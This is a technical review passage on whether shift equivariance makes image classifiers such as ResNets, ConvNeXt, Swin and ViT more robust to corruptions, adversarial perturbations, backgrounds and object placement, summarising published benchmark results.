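Translation invariance, f(T x) = f(x), relates an image only to its own shifted copies. Adding a noise pattern n generally doesn't produce a shifted copy of x, so the equation does not connect f(x + n) with f(x). It only ensures that the noisy image gets the same label in every position, and that label can be wrong. For example, a classifier that labels a picture "day" if its average brightness is above 0.5, and "night" otherwise, is invariant to every cyclic shift. But if the average is 0.51, darkening each pixel by 0.02 changes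 the label to "night".

The same reasoning applies to rotated objects, artistic styles and new backgrounds. Global average pooling averages features from the object and its surroundings, so a new background changes the pooled features even if every layer is equivariant.

Equivariance could still help indirectly. The filters that some equivariant networks use may also remove noise. A small rotation moves each part of a picture only a short distance (one degree moves a point 100 pixels from the centre by 1.7 pixels), so a network that tolerates small shifts may tolerate it too. Finally, anything that improves accuracy on ordinary photographs tends to improve it on unusual ones. Djolonga, Yung and colleagues (2020) evaluated 39 models on 23 robustness measures in *On Robustness and Transferability of Convolutional Neural Networks*. All the measures were highly correlated, and most added little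 information beyond ImageNet accuracy.

### Blurring and corrupted photographs

The most informative experiments change a network's equivariance and as little else as possible. Zhang tested two versions of ResNet-50 on ImageNet-C, a set of ImageNet photographs with 15 kinds of artificial damage. One was the ordinary network, and the other blurred its features before every subsampling step except the first. The table gives error rates for some of these kinds of damage.

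| Corruption | Ordinary ResNet-50 | With five-weight blur |
|---|---|---|
| Gaussian noise | 68.70% | 64.31% |
| Pixelation | 55.24% | 50.81% |
| Fog | 54.61% | 51.84% |
| Motion blur | 61.43% | 61.60% |
| Elastic distortion | 55.24% | 55.29% |
| Average of all 15 | 60.57% | 58.14% |

Blurring helped most against noise and pixelation, which add fine detail that a filter can remove. It did not help against elastic distortion, which moves small regions of the picture by different amounts and is the corruption most like a shift. This pattern suggests that filtering matters more here than equivariance. Blurring also reduced the number of errors by an average of 4.0% on corrupted photographs and by 3.7% on clean ones, which is about what one would expect from a network that is slightly better at everything.

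A second collection, ImageNet-P, consists of short sequences in which a photograph changes a little from frame to frame. On average, the ordinary network's label changed from one frame to the next 7.92% of the time, compared with 6.90% for the blurred network. With blurring, label changes fell by 22% for translation, 17% for rotation, 14% for tilting and 12% for Gaussian noise, but rose by 4% for changes in brightness. Excluding translation, which the method targets, the average fell by about the same amount, from 8.27% to 7.25%. The results for rotation and tilting fit the idea that tolerance of small shifts carries over to other small movements.

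Blurring both makes a network more equivariant and removes fine detail, so these tests cannot separate the two effects. Zhang also found that networks trained with blurring learned smoother kernels, which could reduce their sensitivity to noise. Polyphase sampling does not need a blur, though Chaman and Dokmanić recommend adding one to limit the damage from aliasing. Testing a polyphase network without blur on ImageNet-C would show how much equivariance alone contributes to robustness.

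### Erased and upside-down pictures

Rojas-Gomez and colleagues tested three versions of the Swin-T transformer on altered CIFAR-10 pictures. They used the ordinary model, one trained on cyclically shifted pictures, and one with adaptive patch grids that make it exactly invariant to cyclic shifts. In one test, they erased a randomly sized square, up to 70 pixels wide, from each 224-pixel picture. In the other, they turned the pictures upside down.

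| Version | Accuracy, normal | Accuracy, erased square | Accuracy, upside down | Consistency, upside down |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 90.21% | 87.83% | 50.41% | 82.24% |
| Trained on shifted pictures | 92.32% | 89.23% | 51.74% | 94.67% |
| Adaptive | 93.53% | 90.30% | 52.07% | 100% |

The guarantee held for the altered pictures, as it must mathematically. The adaptive version was also the most accurate in every column, which Rojas-Gomez and colleagues interpret as greater robustness. But it started from a higher accuracy than the ordinary version and lost more. Its accuracy fell by 3.2 points with erased squares and 41.5 points with upside-down pictures, compared with 2.4 and 39.8 for the ordinary version. Its lead over the version trained on shifted pictures shrank from 1.2 points on normal pictures to 0.3 on upside-down ones. The adaptive version was better at the original task,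 but there is no sign that it coped better with the alterations.

### Shift invariance and adversarial attacks

In an adversarial attack, someone who knows the network searches for a tiny change to the pixels that alters the network's output. Singla, Ge and colleagues (2021) argue in *Shift Invariance Can Reduce Adversarial Robustness* that invariance to cyclic shifts can make such attacks easier.

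Their argument starts with linear classifiers, which can be invariant to cyclic shifts only if they rely on total brightness alone. For such a classifier and images of d pixels, Singla and colleagues prove that the largest possible gap, or margin, between two classes is the difference between the nearest values of

(x₁ + x₂ + … + x_d) / √d

in the two classes.

Suppose one class contains a white dot with the value 1 on a grey background of zeros, and the other contains a black dot with the value −1. A classifier that can use the dot's position has a margin of 2, and an attacker has to remove the dot completely, which is a change of size 1 (the square root of the summed squares of the pixel changes). A shift-invariant linear classifier has a margin of only 2/√d, where d is the number of pixels. In an image of 28 by 28 pixels, subtracting 1/784 from every pixel brings the total brightness of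 a white-dot image from 1 down to 0, where the answer is about to flip. This change has a size of 1/28, or about 0.036, and nobody would see it. In larger images, an even smaller change is enough.

Singla and colleagues prove that two kinds of infinitely wide two-layer neural network learn linear boundaries in this example, even though neural networks are not linear in general. The fully connected network learns the boundary with the wide margin, while the convolutional network with global average pooling uses total brightness. Real networks of ordinary width behaved the same way.

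A classifier can be invariant without having this weakness. For example, suppose a classifier adds an image's largest and smallest pixel values and labels the image "white" if the sum is positive. This classifier is also invariant to every cyclic shift. The smallest change that fools it halves the white dot and adds a dark pixel of −0.5 elsewhere, which is a change of size 0.71 however large the image is. The weakness in the dot example therefore comes from combining invariance with a linear boundary, and other invariant networks may avoid it.

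Singla and colleagues also found, in experiments on real images from MNIST and FashionMNIST, that fully connected networks were more robust to attacks than shift-invariant convolutional networks of similar accuracy. In their most controlled test, they trained networks with a single layer of 1,000 kernels, each the size of a 28×28-pixel MNIST image, and varied only the circular padding. Without padding, each kernel fits in only one position, so the layer is fully connected. The network gave the same label under 18% of random shifts without padding and under 98% with the widest padding, but its robustness to attacks fell as the padding grew.

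The evidence from larger networks is weaker because these networks differ in many ways besides shift invariance. Among the convolutional networks tested on ImageNet, AlexNet was the least consistent under shifts and the most robust to attacks. Two vision transformers kept their label under 78% and 84% of shifts, while two BiT networks, which are ResNets with group normalization, did so under 87% and 88%, but the transformers were more robust to attacks.

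A single such difference can explain a gap of this kind. In *Are Transformers More Robust Than CNNs?*, Bai, Mei and colleagues (2021) trained a ResNet-50 and DeiT-S, a small vision transformer, on attacked images, the standard defence. Under a strong attack, the ResNet-50 labelled 32.26% of images correctly and DeiT-S 40.32%. Replacing the ResNet-50's ReLU with GELU, the smoother function that DeiT-S uses, raised the ResNet-50's accuracy to 40.27%. If anything, a smoother function should make a network more shift invariant, because it causes less aliasing.

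Shift invariance can either reduce or increase robustness to adversarial changes, depending on the data. Singla and colleagues built artificial classes from 50 signals each and measured the average size of the change needed to fool a network. For random signals, it was 0.113 for a fully connected network and 0.033 for a shift-invariant one. For sine and cosine waves, it was 0.129 for the fully connected network and 0.272 for the shift-invariant one. The shifted copies of a random signal point in many new directions, while every shifted copy of a wave is a mixture of the original sine and cosine. Singla and colleagues tentatively conclude that invariance reduces robustness when the shifted copies fill more of the input space and so leave a smaller margin between the classes.

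### Convolutional networks and transformers without extra data

Many researchers have compared convolutional networks with transformers on corrupted, restyled and otherwise unusual images. These comparisons are at best indirect evidence about equivariance, because the two families differ in many other ways.

Bai and colleagues tried to make the comparison fair by matching the models' size and accuracy. ResNet-50 has about 25 million weights and DeiT-S about 22 million. They trained both on ImageNet alone for 100 epochs, and both reached about 77% accuracy. They then tested the models on ImageNet-A, ImageNet-C and Stylized-ImageNet, which replaces the textures in photographs but keeps the shapes.

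| Network | ImageNet-A accuracy | ImageNet-C error score | Stylized-ImageNet accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, usual training | 3.2% | 57.9 | 8.3% |
| ResNet-50, best training found | 6.3% | 52.3 | 10.8% |
| ResNet-50, taught by DeiT-S | 5.2% | 54.2 | 9.8% |
| DeiT-S | 12.2% | 48.0 | 13.0% |
| DeiT-S, taught by ResNet-50 | 10.9% | 49.3 | 11.9% |

DeiT-S was ahead on all three test sets, even when each network learned to imitate the other's outputs. Bai and colleagues attribute the advantage mainly to its architecture and describe the effects of training as subtle. But in their results, better training closed a third of the gap on ImageNet-A and more than half on the other two sets. Djolonga and colleagues also point out that ImageNet-A is a biased test, since it consists of photographs that ResNets misclassified. When both families trained for 300 epochs, DeiT-S scored only slightly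 higher on ImageNet-A (19.2%) than a ResNet-101 of otherwise similar accuracy (17.6%), although the ResNet was twice as large.

A training recipe can also reverse a result. In one attack, Bai and colleagues covered up to a tenth of each image with misleading textured patches. DeiT-S still labelled 47.7% of the images correctly, while ResNet-50 labelled 19.7% correctly. DeiT-S had been trained from the start with CutMix, which pastes part of one picture into another. After ResNet-50 was trained with CutMix too, it reached 49.1%.

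Some of the same researchers later questioned whether attention explained the remaining advantage. In *Can CNNs Be More Robust Than Transformers?*, Wang, Bai and colleagues (2022) built purely convolutional networks that were at least as robust as transformers. They cut the input into patches, enlarged the kernels, and used fewer activation and normalization layers. Cutting the input into patches introduces the patch grid, which breaks equivariance for most shifts. A change that makes a network less equivariant can therefore improve its robustness to unusual images.

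In *Delving Deep into the Generalization of Vision Transformers under Distribution Shifts*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues divide distribution shifts into changes of background, pixel-level corruptions, changes of texture and changes of style. They compared DeiT models with a BiT network based on ResNet-50, which they trained both in its usual way and with DeiT's augmentation. Transformers with no more weights than the convolutional networks were over five points more accurate under most types of shift. However, DeiT-S was also more accurate than both BiT versions on ordinary ImageNet photographs, so part of this lead is not due to the distribution shifts.

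For their background test, Zhang and colleagues used ImageNet-9, which replaces a photograph's background with one from another picture of the same class or of a random class. A larger difference in accuracy between these two versions means that the network relies more on the background. DeiT's augmentation made BiT more accurate on these pictures but also increased the difference. The researchers conclude that the transformers rely less on backgrounds because of their architecture.

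### Pretraining and newer convolutional networks

The results are different for ConvNeXt, a newer convolutional design. *An Impartial Take to the CNN vs Transformer Robustness Contest* (Pinto, Torr and Dokania, 2022) compared BiT and ConvNeXt with the original vision transformer (ViT) and Swin, all pretrained on ImageNet-21k and fine-tuned on ImageNet. ImageNet-R contains cartoons, origami and other renditions of objects, and ImageNet-Sketch contains drawings. The last column shows the difference in accuracy between matching and random backgrounds, in percentage points.

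| Network | Type | ImageNet | ImageNet-R | ImageNet-A | ImageNet-Sketch | Background difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ConvNeXt-L | Convolutional | 86.29% | 64.57% | 58.23% | 50.08% | 3.56 |
| Swin-L | Transformer | 85.83% | 64.24% | 59.52% | 48.87% | 4.52 |
| ViT-L/16 | Transformer | 84.38% | 61.54% | 47.08% | 45.96% | 4.00 |
| ViT-B/16 | Transformer | 78.01% | 43.15% | 24.17% | 18.18% | 4.34 |
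| BiT-R152x2 | Convolutional | 78.00% | 48.02% | 27.15% | 35.70% | 4.95 |
| BiT-R50x1 | Convolutional | 74.03% | 39.87% | 10.97% | 27.34% | 7.00 |

ConvNeXt-L and Swin-L have about the same number of weights and had nearly the same results. ViT-B/16 and BiT-R152x2 are equally accurate on ImageNet, but BiT, the convolutional network, scored higher on all three sets of unusual images, including by 17.5 points on drawings. It is also 2.7 times larger. The smallest BiT relied on backgrounds more than any transformer did, consistent with Zhang and colleagues' findings, but ConvNeXt relied on them least of all. On pictures with one object's shape and another's texture, ViT-L/16 was clearly best and Swin was worse than ConvNeXt.

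Differences within the convolutional family are larger than those between the best members of each family. Preparing the test images differently raised the same BiT-R50x1's score from 74.03% to 80.05% on ImageNet and from 10.97% to 26.89% on ImageNet-A.

Pinto and colleagues also tested whether attention protects against shortcuts. They fine-tuned the networks on images that combined a handwritten digit with a CIFAR-10 photograph, either of which was enough to determine the label. Replacing the photograph with a random one hardly affected accuracy, but replacing the digit reduced it to about chance. Both families had learned to rely almost entirely on the digit, which was the simpler cue.

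The amount of pretraining also has a large effect on robustness. When Djolonga and colleagues pretrained a large ResNet on 13 million images instead of 1 million, and for ten times as many steps, its errors fell by 20% to 30% on most tests with unusual images. A larger network reduced errors by a further 5% to 20%. When one network has seen more data than another, as in some early studies that favoured transformers, the extra data alone can therefore produce a large gap between them.

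### Objects pasted onto new backgrounds

Djolonga and colleagues created the SI-Score test set to find out whether larger models and more data improve robustness by making networks less sensitive to an object's location, size and orientation. The test set varies these factors separately. It contains 614 objects from 62 ImageNet classes, cut out of photographs and pasted onto 867 nature scenes that had no prominent objects.

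- For location, each object covers 20% of the picture and its centre moves over a grid of 21 by 21 positions.
- For size, the object stays at the centre and covers from 1% to 100% of the picture.
- For rotation, it stays at the centre and turns in steps of 20 degrees, at four different sizes.

With more pretraining data, accuracy became more even across object locations, sizes and angles, especially in the larger of two ResNets. Accuracy improved more for objects near the edge of the image than for those near the centre. These gains in robustness to location, size and rotation came from more data and a larger model, not from a change in equivariance.

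In *SI-Score*, Yung, Romijnders and colleagues (2021) used the same images to compare vision transformers with BiT networks of similar ImageNet accuracy. They divided each network's accuracy at a position by its accuracy at its best position. By this measure, the transformers did much better near the edges and slightly better at most other positions away from the centre. Yung and colleagues suggest that the zero padding in BiT's convolutions may explain the difference. They also looked for a pattern of good and bad positions that matched the transformers' patches and found none, although their grid steps of about four pixels were too coarse to rule out smaller effects.

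The backgrounds make these results harder to interpret. *Towards Predicting the Success of Transfer-based Attacks by Quantifying Shared Feature Representations* (2024) notes that some objects appear in surroundings where they rarely occur. An image of a toaster in a meadow, for example, tests reliance on context as well as location. Dividing by the result at the best position removes a penalty that is the same everywhere, but not one that grows towards the edge. An object centred on a corner of the picture may be only a quarter visible, which gives the misleading background more influence. Most BiT networks in Pinto and colleagues' test relied on backgrounds more than ViT did, so this could explain part of the transformers' advantage near the edges.

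An object that is partly outside the frame is also harder to recognise. Djolonga and colleagues got similar results for their ResNets after removing pictures in which less than half, or less than three quarters, of the object was visible. Yung and colleagues do not report the same check for the comparison with transformers.

The transformers' advantage in location did not reliably extend to object size or rotation. Among networks trained only on ImageNet, BiT was slightly better than ViT-B/16 at recognising small objects and perhaps slightly better with rotated ones. Among networks pretrained on ImageNet-21k, the two types were about equal for size, and the transformer was slightly better for rotation. A ResNet-50 with group normalization was more robust to location than one with batch normalization, and seemed slightly more robust to rotation. It was more accurate on small objects but less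 accurate on those that covered at least 40% of the picture.
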